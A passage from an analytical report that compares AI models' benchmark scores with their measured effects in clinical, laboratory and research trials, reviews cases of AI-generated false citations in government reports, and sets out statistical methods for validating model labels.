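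The later error rates also reflect both the tool and the coaching clinicians received in using it. During the first month, clinicians with the tool left nearly as many red alerts unresolved as colleagues who were not shown the alerts, and they made 4% fewer treatment errors, a difference that was not statistically significant. Penda sped up the tool, which had been slow for many clinicians, and then coached those who had it, told them how they ranked against each other, and praised those who used it well. The share of their visits with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%, while the other group's stayed at about 40%.

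The raters saw only the records, so a clinician who asked the right question but didn't write down the answer could be rated as having made an error. A tool that prompts for fuller notes can therefore reduce rated errors without changing the patient's care. In phone calls eight days later, 3.8% of the tool group's patients said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered. OpenAI funded the study, chose the raters and had staff among the researchers, which is another reason to want an independent trial.

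### Patients after two weeks

Agweyu and colleagues ran that trial in 16 Penda clinics with a nearly identical tool, which again used GPT-4o. They randomly gave 52 of 103 clinical officers access to the tool, then enrolled 9,691 of the officers' patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included a return with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned transfer to more advanced care, or a serious safety event. Callers collected the outcome information and physicians decided which cases counted as failures, without knowing whether a patient's officer had access to the tool.

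In a review of 2,000 visits, the records again improved with the tool. The odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.25 to 2.34), and those of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high. But treatment failure did not differ significantly between the groups. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the tool group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with the tool (interval 0.55 to 1.08).

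Physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, but clinicians again did not act on much of the advice. They followed it fully in only 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The reviewing physicians considered the clinician's decision unjustified in 716 cases. At least 521 of those must be cases where the clinician did not fully follow the advice. Unlike in the earlier study, the researchers added no incentives to use the tool, so the trial is a better guide to what happens when an organisation simply introduces it.

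Some control clinicians may also have learned from the tool before the trial, which started in the same chain of clinics four days after Penda's first rollout ended. Korom and colleagues had found that clinicians with the tool gradually triggered fewer red alerts, so former users may have kept some of the benefit. That would make the two groups more alike and the tool look less useful than it is.

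Patients' health may also change little for a simpler reason. If raters find treatment errors in about half of all visits but treatment fails within two weeks in only about 2%, most of those errors can't be causing failure in that time. Many of the illnesses get better anyway, and untreated high blood pressure may not do visible harm for years.

### Why the raw and adjusted figures disagree

In the raw figures, the odds of failure were slightly higher with the tool than in the control group (odds ratio 1.08). After adjustment, they were lower with the tool (0.77). Both can be correct calculations from the same data, because the two groups' patients came from the clinics in different proportions. The tool group had 1,088 patients at the Zimmerman clinic and 90 at Pipeline, while the control group had 401 and 585.

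This can reverse a result. In a hypothetical example, treatment without the tool fails for 4% of patients at clinic X and 1% at clinic Y, perhaps because X gets sicker patients. The tool reduces failures by a quarter at both clinics.

| | Clinic X | Clinic Y | Both clinics |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 90 of 3,000 (3%) | 12 of 1,600 (0.75%) | 102 of 4,600 (2.2%) |
| Without it | 64 of 1,600 (4%) | 30 of 3,000 (1%) | 94 of 4,600 (2.0%) |

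The tool reduces failures at each clinic, but its users have more failures in total because most of them work at the clinic with sicker patients. Comparing patients within each clinic removes this distortion. Chance could have a similar effect, for instance by putting a few busy clinicians with many failures in the tool group.

The adjustment is therefore reasonable and more informative than the raw comparison. But it has to separate the effects of 16 clinics and 103 clinicians using only 196 failures, fewer than two per clinician, so the estimate must depend partly on the assumptions of the statistical model. Agweyu and colleagues also report that the estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics. This is weaker support than it sounds, because their method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

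The interval from 0.55 to 1.08 means the data are compatible with anything from 45% lower to 8% higher odds of failure. In absolute terms, Agweyu and colleagues estimate five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. A reduction of five would be worthwhile for a tool that costs $0.04 per patient in model fees, but the trial can't confirm or rule out a benefit.

The researchers designed the trial to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%, an ambitious target. If the tool instead reduced failures by 16%, as Korom and colleagues found for diagnostic errors, the rate would fall only to about 1.7%. A trial would need roughly 55,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting that change, or about 83,000 with the allowance that Agweyu and colleagues made for similarities among each clinician's patients. Rare harms are even harder to detect. Reviewers attributed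 none of the 33 hospitalisations and deaths to the tool, but the trial was too small to show that the tool is as safe as ordinary care.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

Leading models had outperformed experts on written questions about biological knowledge and troubleshooting, which suggested that they could greatly help people doing laboratory biology. This matters for security as well as research, because a model that teaches novices advanced techniques could also help someone who wants to cause harm. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The researchers chose the models for their scores on relevant benchmarks.

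After eight weeks, 4 of the 77 people with models (5.2%) had completed the core set of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). Before the trial, experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of people with models and 12% of those without would complete them.

These figures make the trial look more conclusive than it is. With only nine successes in total, it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate stages tracked. On the cell-growing task, 68.8% of those with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The forecasters had expected a ratio of 27 to 12, or 2.25,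 which is within that interval.

Lack of training doesn't fully explain the weak result. Everyone had taken a four-hour course on using language models, and people who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Short training in writing prompts may not be enough for someone who can't tell when the answer is wrong. On one of the harder tasks, participants with models requested materials sooner but got the request right only about as often as the others, because the models often gave incorrect answers. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

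Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as a worst-case estimate of risk. The models they tested date from mid-2025, and later models, or systems with specialised tools, could help more.

### Checking published social science

*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) studied 288 researchers, from master's students to professors. At seven events in 2024, the organisers randomly divided them into 103 teams and gave each team a published social science study with its data and code. The teams had seven hours to reproduce selected results, look for coding errors and propose further checks of the conclusions.

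Some teams worked without AI, and others could use ChatGPT however they liked. People in the AI-led teams weren't allowed to read the article, code or data themselves and had to do everything through ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-4 and later GPT-4o.

| | Human only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
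| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

ChatGPT had little room to improve the reproduction rate, because teams without it already succeeded 94% of the time. The organisers had reproduced the same results beforehand with small adjustments, such as changing file paths. Finding errors was harder. Teams with ChatGPT found less than half as many major errors as teams without it. This difference was statistically significant, but the difference in minor errors was not.

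Major errors were those that could affect a study's conclusions, such as a wrongly defined variable. One possible explanation is that people accepted ChatGPT's reading of the code instead of checking it against the article. Another is that time spent writing prompts left less time for reading. The trial's results are consistent with both explanations. Members of the assisted teams said afterwards that ChatGPT had sped up their work, although they were not measurably faster at reproducing results.

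The 37% for AI-led teams is badly out of date as a measure of what models can do. It was also imprecise, with an uncertainty range of about 23% to 54% because there were only 35 teams, and the researchers regard it as a lower bound. Today's agents can open files, run code and correct it without a person relaying messages, and *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) reports that they succeed at reproducing such findings. For *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), five people reproduced 20 papers with and without a GPT-5.4 agent. All five also co-wrote the study, so it can't show how researchers with no stake in it would use the agent.

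Better agents may also move the problem to the people who check their work. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (Farach, 2026) describes a pilot in which teams used Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot to write a research paper under deadline pressure. The teams produced material faster than they could evaluate it together, and each person's private sessions with a model made it harder for teammates to follow each other's work. The pilot suggests that information can get lost between colleagues as well as between a person and a model, but it had no control group, so it can't show that AI made the papers worse.

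### Where the trials agree and differ

In all of these trials, people got less benefit than the models' test scores might suggest. The British trial provides the most direct evidence, because Bean and colleagues measured the same models on the same scenarios with and without users. For the other trials, the comparison is with separate tests, often of different models, so some of the gap may reflect a difference in the tasks.

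People did better with models in some trials and worse in others. With a model, medical students diagnosed far more cases correctly, and Kenyan clinicians kept better records. But members of the public using a model named fewer relevant conditions than people using a search engine, and social scientists using a model found fewer major errors. Expertise explains only some of this difference, since the social scientists were experts too.

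The design of the tool may matter as much. AI Consult reads the record by itself, so the clinician doesn't have to know what to ask or remember to ask it. This removes much of one problem that Bean and colleagues found, which is that users leave out information. Users can still ignore good advice, the second problem in that study, but Penda reduced this by making the tool respond faster and by coaching its staff.

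Models also helped more clearly with outcomes close to what a model produces, such as a diagnosis or a set of notes. Their effect on whether patients recovered or novices completed the laboratory work remains uncertain. Better text may often make little difference to such results, or the benefit may have been hard to detect because treatment failures and completed laboratory projects were both rare. Larger trials could test the second explanation, but a hospital cannot rule out the first by reporting only that its notes improved.

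## How accuracy figures can lead to premature adoption

Organisations often adopt a model before anyone has measured its effect on the outcome they care about. An accuracy figure can encourage this. A developer publishes the figure, journalists or vendors present it as a measure of general ability, and a buyer takes it as evidence that the model will work on a different task. Staff who have heard that the model is accurate then check its output less. There is some evidence for each step, but little that traces a single score through to a harmful decision.

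### From a published score to a purchase

Ganhotra describes how SWE-bench Verified scores became a regular part of launch announcements, sales presentations and executive briefings before OpenAI abandoned the benchmark. Developers now also publish scores that outsiders can't check. In its GPT-5.5 announcement, OpenAI reports that the model scored 73.1% on an internal software test, compared with 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but doesn't explain what the test contains or how the company vetted it.

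According to Ganhotra, the trade press reports coding scores as proof that a model is ready for business use. The medical equivalent is the claim that a model "passes the medical licensing exam", which can be true even if the model doesn't help its users. In the British trial, the models generally scored above the pass mark on exam questions, yet people using them named fewer relevant conditions than people without them. A pass also means more for a person than for a model. Someone who passes has usually spent years in medical school and examined real patients, so the result is a sign of skills that the exam doesn't test and that a model with the same mark may lack.

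Experts greatly overestimated how well novices with models would do in the biology laboratory trial. They also overestimated how well novices without models would do, so part of their error came from misjudging how hard the work was.

Ganhotra cites a survey of 100 chief information officers, which found that companies had come to use external benchmark scores routinely when choosing a model. The scores may decide the choice or only exclude weak models, which is a reasonable use of a benchmark. To illustrate the harm, Ganhotra describes a hypothetical engineering director who sees a score of 70% in a sales presentation and reorganises a team around the model.

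The evidence that buyers skip their own tests is better. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) write that health systems commonly introduce sepsis prediction tools without validating them internally. This means that many relied on somebody else's figures, though it doesn't show why they chose the tools.

### When staff check less

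*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports randomized experiments in which laypeople made predictions, saw a model's predictions and could then change their own. Their trust in the model depended on both its stated accuracy and the accuracy they observed, and the observed accuracy could change the effect of the stated figure. This is only indirect evidence about officials and scientists using language models. However, someone who uses a model to draft briefings may rarely find out which claims were wrong, and so has little experience to weigh against the published figure.

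Checking less is reasonable if the tool makes fewer errors, but it becomes overreliance when people cut checking so much that more errors get through. Suppose an office produces 1,000 citations with a tool that gets 90% of them right. Staff check them all and catch three quarters of the 100 errors, so 25 remain. The office then buys a tool with 96% accuracy, and staff check only one citation in five. At the same catch rate, they find 6 of the 40 errors and miss 34, so more errors reach the reader even though the tool is more accurate. To leave no more than 25 errors, staff would have to check at least half the citations.

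Checking also becomes more tedious. Staff who check every citation find about one error in every 13 with the old tool but only about one in every 33 with the new one, so they could easily stop expecting to find any.

People can also rely on a model too little. In the Kenyan patient trial, clinicians often disregarded alerts that physicians later judged sound. By contrast, the Scottish officials who checked the consultation tool's labels worked so fast that they may have accepted some too readily. Neither study varied the accuracy figure that users saw, so neither can show how much it affects their checking.

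### The Epic sepsis model

The best-documented case of early adoption involves an older kind of software, a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals used it. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher risk score than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

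In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis model on their own hospital's patients and found an AUROC of 0.63. One of them said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis differently, using billing codes. The researchers considered that definition imprecise and not the one that matters to patients. Wong and colleagues suggest that the difference in results may also come from the model's use of antibiotic orders as predictors. A doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect an infection, so a prediction could count as correct even if it came too late to help.

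According to Healthcare Innovation (2021), no one had independently validated the model before the Michigan study. Hospitals had adopted it with only the developer's figures to go on. Those figures may not have been what persuaded them. The model came from the company that supplied their records system, so convenience may have mattered more.

Epic released a second version in November 2022. It uses a clinical definition of sepsis, and hospitals can train it on their own records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, all of which had trained it locally. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86, and the AUROCs in this outside test were similar or higher. The table also shows the results when each hospital sets the alert threshold to catch 60% of the sepsis cases included in the analysis.

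| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Flagged visits that really had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

MetroHealth has the best AUROC, but a flag there is less likely to be correct than one in Oregon, because sepsis is much rarer among its patients. The last row covers patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available. The model can't make reliable predictions that early. If those patients count as missed, the share of cases caught at Michigan falls from 60% to 42%.

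The first three rows also count each visit once, whereas the software calculates a new score every 15 minutes. When Wong and colleagues counted individual scores, staff would have had to respond to 21 to 35 alerts for each one that correctly predicted sepsis in the next 12 hours. The AUROC for that period was lower, at 0.75 to 0.85 across the four health systems. Many studies of such models count patients instead, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Both methods are valid, but counting individual scores is closer to what a nurse experiences during a shift.

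The first version stayed in use after the 2021 study, and more than 100 organisations still had it in August 2025. Another 95, with 731 hospitals between them, had moved to the second version, although no external study across several health systems had yet tested it. The problem extends beyond sepsis. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's prediction models performed worse and less consistently in outside studies than in the company's own reports.

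### Invented sources in government reports

Reports of failures with language models more often describe how people used the output than why they chose the model. In July 2025, the consulting firm Deloitte gave Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations a review of the system for penalising job seekers who don't meet their obligations. An academic noticed false references and told a journalist, who asked the department about them in August. Letters in the department's *Documents released under FOI* describe what happened next.

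The report attributed two nonexistent works to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford and cited them on six pages. It also cited another article that seemed to be invented, gave a real one the wrong title, and made errors in summarising a court case. The department had approved AI tools for analysing computer code. Deloitte also used generative AI to complete citations and summarise the court case, and acknowledged that this had probably contributed to the errors. A senior official complained that Deloitte had apologised for badly transcribed citations without telling the department that AI was the cause.

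Deloitte refunded more than A$97,000 of a contract originally worth about A$440,000, CFO Dive reported. In a letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted that its staff had not followed appropriate review processes. It stood by the report's findings and recommendations. The department published a corrected report in October 2025 and replaced that version in February 2026.

The cause of the errors is less certain in the US government's "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health, published in May 2025. The report listed the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes as first author of a study on adolescent anxiety, but she told NOTUS reporters that the paper wasn't real. At least seven citations were faulty. PolitiFact counts four papers that don't exist and three whose findings the report misrepresented, and names generative AI as the likely cause. The White House blamed "formatting issues"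 and declined to comment on whether anyone had used AI. Kennard and Manto (2025) report in *'Make America Healthy Again' Report Cites Nonexistent Studies* that a new version appeared within hours of the White House's response, with five of the invented citations replaced by different references.

The first of two later cases in the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador was the Education Accord, a ten-year plan for schools and universities that cost C$755,000. Radio-Canada found at least 15 false citations in the plan, and the government removed it from its website and hired an outside firm to check every reference. The education department later confirmed that AI had generated the false citations, according to The Independent's *PCs suggest A.I. errors in Education Accord originated within government*. The two professors who led the work said they could only assume that the errors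 arose within government.

The second was a C$1.6 million plan for health staffing, written by Deloitte. The Independent found that it had at least four citations to papers that don't exist. The report used invented papers to draw conclusions about cost-effectiveness, Fortune (2025) reported. According to CTV News, the plan was meant to guide ten years of hiring, and one of the invented papers supposedly compared the cost of recruiting health workers locally and overseas. Deloitte acknowledged that the citations were wrong but stood by the plan, according to Global News' *Deloitte report for Newfoundland government found to have apparently false citations*.

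### Policies and decisions in 2026

South Africa published a draft national AI policy for comment in April 2026 and withdrew it the same month. The news outlet News24 had found that several of the journals the draft cited were fictitious, according to ITWeb (2026). The responsible minister called unverified AI citations the most plausible explanation, according to Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026). Because the policy was still a draft, the errors did no direct harm beyond delay and embarrassment.

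In June 2026, the US Department of Health and Human Services required every recipient of its teen pregnancy prevention grants to teach "body literacy", an understanding of how a healthy body works. By law, three quarters of the money is for programmes that rigorous evaluation has proved effective. The department supported the new requirement with seven footnotes. According to Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026), a lawyer for the organisations challenging the policy found that two of the cited papers did not exist and three were credited to journals that had never published them. Real articles with similar titles did not support the claims. One, which the department had cited on decisions by adolescents, was about sexually transmitted infections among adults with multiple partners.

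*Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Cooper, 2026) blocked the policy until a final ruling. The judge wrote that fake citations were a hallmark of AI, but did not establish that anyone had used AI. The broader legal problem was that the department had imposed conditions without adequate justification, and real citations might not have fixed that.

In October 2025, an advisory group in Birmingham banned supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match on public safety grounds, following advice from West Midlands Police. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) reports that the police had used false information from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, without authorisation or basic checks. The false information included a match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place.

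The police cited the fictitious match about a week after the ban, so it can't have caused the original decision. But a letter they sent to the advisory group six days before the ban contained questionable claims about violence in Amsterdam, some of them from an AI search. The committee blamed confirmation bias, and the police also had genuine intelligence that the match was high-risk, so we can't know what they would have recommended without Copilot. The chief constable twice told MPs that the false match had not come from AI, then corrected this in writing. *Inaccurate evidence from AI tool led to police pursuing ban* (Harris, 2026) reports that the affair forced him out of his job.

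No evidence has emerged that a benchmark score influenced the decision to use AI in any of these cases. In each, people relied on AI output without verifying it. The police had not authorised Copilot, and Deloitte used AI for tasks outside those the Australian department had approved, so in both cases people used a tool for work that nobody had assessed it for. Better benchmarks might not have changed this, but searching for each cited title would have exposed most of the invented sources.

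### Why cases can't give a failure rate

These are seven cases, counting the two Canadian reports separately. They don't establish a failure rate, which also depends on how many similar documents people have written with AI and what share of the faulty ones came to light. If there were 2,000 such documents, the rate would be 0.35% if journalists and lawyers found every faulty one, but 7%, or 140 documents, if they found only one in 20.

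The cases are also a biased sample of errors. An invented paper is unusually easy to expose because a reader can search for the title or email the supposed author. Readers can't detect a biased count of survey responses or a summary that applies a finding too widely this way. AI-assisted reports with accurate references rarely make the news, and critics look harder at expensive or controversial documents. The lawyers in the US grant case, for example, had a strong reason to check every footnote.

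People made citation errors long before chatbots, but the cases don't show how often they made them. Researchers could estimate how the error rate changed by checking every reference in a random sample of government reports from before and after chatbots became common. They would also need to know which of the later reports involved AI.

### The cost of waiting

The strongest argument for early adoption is that people working without language models also make errors. In the first Kenyan study, physicians found treatment errors in more than half of the visits to clinicians without the tool. Medical students with a language model put the right diagnosis first more than twice as often as those without one. If a tool reduces such errors, patients face avoidable errors during every month that a hospital spends testing it.

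There is little direct evidence of how much harm late adoption causes. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour of delay in treating sepsis to 4% higher mortality. This figure is for late treatment, but it allows a rough estimate of the harm from late adoption. Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 sepsis patients a year, 100 of whom die, and an alert would bring treatment forward by an hour for a quarter of the patients. If the link is causal, adopting the alert a year later would result in about one more death.

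However, an earlier alert doesn't guarantee earlier treatment. When the second version of Epic's model correctly predicted sepsis, its alert typically came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before clinicians showed signs of recognising the condition. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether patients then received treatment sooner or were more likely to survive.

The same study provides better evidence of extra work for staff. When both versions were set to catch 60% of cases, between 7% and 14% of the first version's flags were correct, compared with 13% to 26% of the second's. Hospitals that kept the first version probably dealt with about twice as many false alarms for each real case as they would have with the second.

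The second Kenyan trial shows how waiting for certainty can be the wrong choice. Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the tool prevented five treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer failures to one more. If the central estimate is right, a chain of clinics with 100,000 patients a year would have about 500 avoidable failures if it waited a year to adopt the tool. At the unfavourable end of the range, using the tool for that year would cause about 100 extra failures. Because the tool is cheap, a clinic could reasonably start using it before a larger trial settles whether it reduces failures, provided the clinic keeps monitoring for rare harms.

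This reasoning depends on having a trial with patients. A benchmark score gives no comparable range for the effect on health, so it can't show whether a delay would cause 500 treatment failures or prevent them. The case for speed is also weaker when checking takes little time, as with the US grant policy, which verifying seven footnotes would barely have delayed.

Early adoption can also make later testing harder. Wong and colleagues would ideally have run both versions of Epic's model without showing doctors the alerts, but the hospitals already depended on them for patient care. Alerts may prompt doctors to order more cultures and antibiotics, which are part of the study's definition of sepsis. More flagged patients would then count as having sepsis, making the model look more accurate than it is. The researchers found no significant change in recorded sepsis after the new version arrived,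 which makes a large bias less likely. But the hospitals had used the first version for years, so this comparison can't show how much sepsis they would have recorded without alerts.

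## What validation studies would justify reliance

Hospitals that adopted Epic's first sepsis model based on the developer's figures could have tested it on their own records beforehand. An organisation that wants to rely on a language model can do the same, starting with studies that take days and moving to expensive ones only if the model passes. Suppose a ministry has received 10,000 responses to a consultation on a proposed rule and wants a model to label each one as supportive or not.

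| Study | Question | Reason to stop | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define the decision | How much error is tolerable? | Nobody can agree on a limit | A few meetings |
| Test a fresh local sample | How often is the model wrong on these responses? | Errors exceed the limit, overall or in an important group | 33 hours |
| Repeat runs and reword prompts | Does the result depend on the run or the wording? | It changes by more than the limit | A few hours |
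| Silent trial | Does the model work on live cases? | Files fail to load, or errors increase | 20 hours |
| Test with staff | Do officials do better with the model than without it? | They gain neither accuracy nor time | 220 hours |
| Staged release | Does performance last? | Monthly checks find too many errors | 7 hours a month |
| Revalidation | Is a new version at least as good? | It does worse on cases that matter | 13 hours per change |

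The hours are rough estimates, assuming that labelling a response takes two minutes and that, except in the staff test, two people label each response. For comparison, one person would need about 330 hours to label all 10,000.

### Defining the decision

The ministry will redraft the rule if fewer than 40% of responses support it, and it needs to know that share to within 4 percentage points. It records both numbers before anyone sees a result, so that an official who likes the rule can't decide afterwards that 35% is enough support or that a larger margin of error is acceptable. Even if every response is labelled accurately, the share describes only the people who chose to respond, who may differ from the general public.

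Other people may need something different from the same labels. Mondal and Bhardwaj propose listing everyone a system affects, and their goals, before choosing any measure. In their hypothetical example, a company considers a coding assistant for 5,000 engineers. The usual tests treat them all as "the developer", but senior, junior and security engineers want different things from it. In the ministry, the minister wants the total, while officials want to know which responses to read first. If the model also flags responses that report a danger to someone's safety, it could get the total right and still miss most of those responses.

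The ministry should also name in advance the groups it will check separately, such as regions or types of organisation. If the ministry tested 20 groups and the model performed the same for all of them, the ministry would still have a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference at the usual 5% level.

### Testing a fresh sample

The ministry draws 500 of the 10,000 responses at random. Two officials label each one without seeing the model's label or each other's, because people tend to accept a label they are shown, as the Scottish officials who checked the Consult tool may have done. A third official settles disagreements.

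Picking responses that look difficult would be a poor substitute for selecting them at random. NIST's *New Report*, which introduces the statistical guide by Keller and colleagues, describes results for 22 models on GPQA Diamond in which a question's difficulty for the models was only weakly related to its writer's difficulty rating.

Suppose the sample gives these results.

| | People: supportive | People: not supportive | Total |
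|---|---|---|---|
| Model: supportive | 140 | 55 | 195 |
| Model: not supportive | 20 | 285 | 305 |
| Total | 160 | 340 | 500 |

The model's labels match people's on 425 of the 500 responses, an accuracy of 85%. But its mistakes don't cancel out, so it labels 39% of the sample supportive, while people label 32% supportive.

A fair comparison also requires an error rate for current practice, which might be one official labelling hundreds of responses in an afternoon. The ministry can have several officials label the same sample under normal time pressure and compare their labels with the agreed ones. If the officials are right 84% of the time, the model's 85% looks acceptable. The baseline would be too strict if it came from experts with unlimited time and too lenient if it came from untrained temporary staff.

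Some responses have no clear label. Suppose both officials call 135 of the 500 responses supportive and disagree about another 50, half of which the third official then counts as supportive. Depending on how the ministry treats those 50, support in the sample could be from 27% to 37%. The ministry should report this range as well as the final 32%, because a different third official might have decided differently. Even if the officials agreed on every response, the model's labels could still lead to a wrong conclusion. Baumann and colleagues found no significant relationship between how well human coders agreed on a task and how often a model's labels led to wrong conclusions.

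### Correcting the total

The model labels 40% of all 10,000 responses as supportive, which is just enough to keep the rule as it is. In the random sample, its figure for support was 7 points too high, so the ministry subtracts 7 points and gets 33%.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this correction into a general method. It needs no assumptions about how the model works or how accurate it is. For a simple percentage, the 95% margin of error is

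1.96 × √(variance of the model's errors / n + variance of the model's labels / N),

where n is the number of responses that people check and N is the number that only the model labels. The error is +1 for the 55 responses that only the model called supportive, −1 for the 20 that only people did, and 0 for the rest. Its variance is 75/500 − (35/500)², or about 0.145. The variance of the labels is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. With n = 500 and N = 10,000, the margin is about 3.5 points.

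If the ministry ignored the model and used only the 500 hand labels, it would estimate 32% with a margin of 4.1 points. The model therefore narrows the margin only slightly. Both intervals are entirely below 40%, so the ministry should redraft the rule, although the model's uncorrected figure pointed the other way. (The formula treats the responses as a sample of a larger population. If the ministry cares only about these 10,000, the margins are about 3.3 and 4.0 points.)

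The method depends on random sampling. Suppose officials instead check the first 500 responses to arrive, which come mostly from professional bodies that state their position clearly. The model might overstate support by only 1 point in those responses, and the ministry would report 39%. Replacing hard-to-read handwritten letters in the sample with typed ones would cause a similar error.

### Comparing groups

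Ministries often want more than a single total. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) describes design-based supervised learning, which corrects each response so that researchers can use the results in a regression, for example to compare regions. In the paper's simulation, uncorrected labels with 90% accuracy produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time, a problem the correction fixed.

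In its simplest form, the method gives each response the value

model's label + (person's label − model's label) / probability of checking,

and leaves out the second part if nobody checked the response. In the ministry's sample, the probability is 500/10,000, or 0.05, so each disagreement counts 20 times. A response that only the model called supportive gets 1 − 20 = −19. This is meaningless for one response, but the average over all 10,000 is 40% − 20 × 35/10,000, or 33% again. Egami and colleagues also train a second program to predict people's labels from the model's label and other information, which can make the estimates more precise.

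The ministry can check some responses with a higher probability than others, as long as it knows each response's probability and none is zero. For example, it could check 20% of responses from a small region and 4% of the rest. The method doesn't work for a later consultation whose responses nobody has sampled.

Checking each group separately removes the false gaps that appear when error rates differ between groups, but it requires a larger sample. If the ministry splits its 500 checks equally between two regions of the same size, the margin on the difference between them is about 7 points, twice the margin on the total. Reducing it to 3.5 points would take about 2,600 checks. A ministry that can't do that many can still publish the total, but should not claim that one region is slightly more supportive than the other.

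### When the correction doesn't help

The simple correction can be worse than hand-coding alone if the model is inaccurate, as *PPI++* (2023) points out. In the ministry's case this would happen if the model and people disagreed on more than about 21% of responses. *PPI++* solves this by giving the model's labels a weight λ:

estimate = people's share in the sample + λ × (model's overall share − model's share in the sample).

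Setting λ = 1 gives the simple correction, 32 + (40 − 39) = 33%, and setting λ = 0 gives the estimate from hand-coding alone. The best weight for the ministry's data is about 0.62, which gives an estimate of 32.6% and a margin of about 3.1 points.

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives a rule of thumb: the weighted method reduces the number of hand labels required by a fraction of about R², the squared correlation between the model's labels and people's. Here R² is 0.47. For a margin of error of 3 points, the ministry would need about 520 hand labels with the model and 930 without it. It can get a rough estimate of R² from a pilot of 100 responses before committing to the full study.

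The weight is estimated from the checked responses, so it can be wrong when there are few of them. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that for data that follow a bell curve, the weighted method beats hand-coding only if the correlation is above 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of checked items. That threshold is 0.24 with 20 checked items and 0.04 with 500. The formula for yes-or-no labels is more complicated, but the result is similar. The ministry's correlation of 0.68 is high enough for the total, but a weak model could make the estimate worse for a small group with 20 checks. The paper also notes that the method is close to techniques survey statisticians have used for decades, so a ministry's own statisticians may already know how to apply it.

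Baumann and colleagues found less support for corrections. Simply replacing some of the model's labels with human ones still gave false positives in 30% to 38% of cases. One correction reduced this to the intended 5% with 100 human labels. But corrections could also add up to 60 percentage points to the share of real effects that researchers missed or reversed. On average, using 1,000 human labels and no model led to the fewest wrong conclusions.

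The small size of the datasets may partly explain this result, since the 1,000 labels could make up as much as 70% of the texts, and a model has little to add when people have already read most of the material. The ministry's 500 labels cover only 5% of its responses, so a model may add more there. Still, the ministry should compare the corrected margin with the margin from hand-coding before assuming the model helped.

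An easy improvement is to save the model's probability for each label. If the model gives one response a 51% chance of being supportive and another a 99% chance, both become "supportive" and the difference is lost. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) finds that keeping the probabilities can make the corrected estimate noticeably more precise.

### Looking for rare errors

A corrected total doesn't show whether the model makes rare, serious errors. If such an error occurs with probability p, the chance of seeing none in n independent outputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, which is therefore the upper 95% confidence limit after n outputs with no such error.

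| Outputs with no serious error | 95% upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

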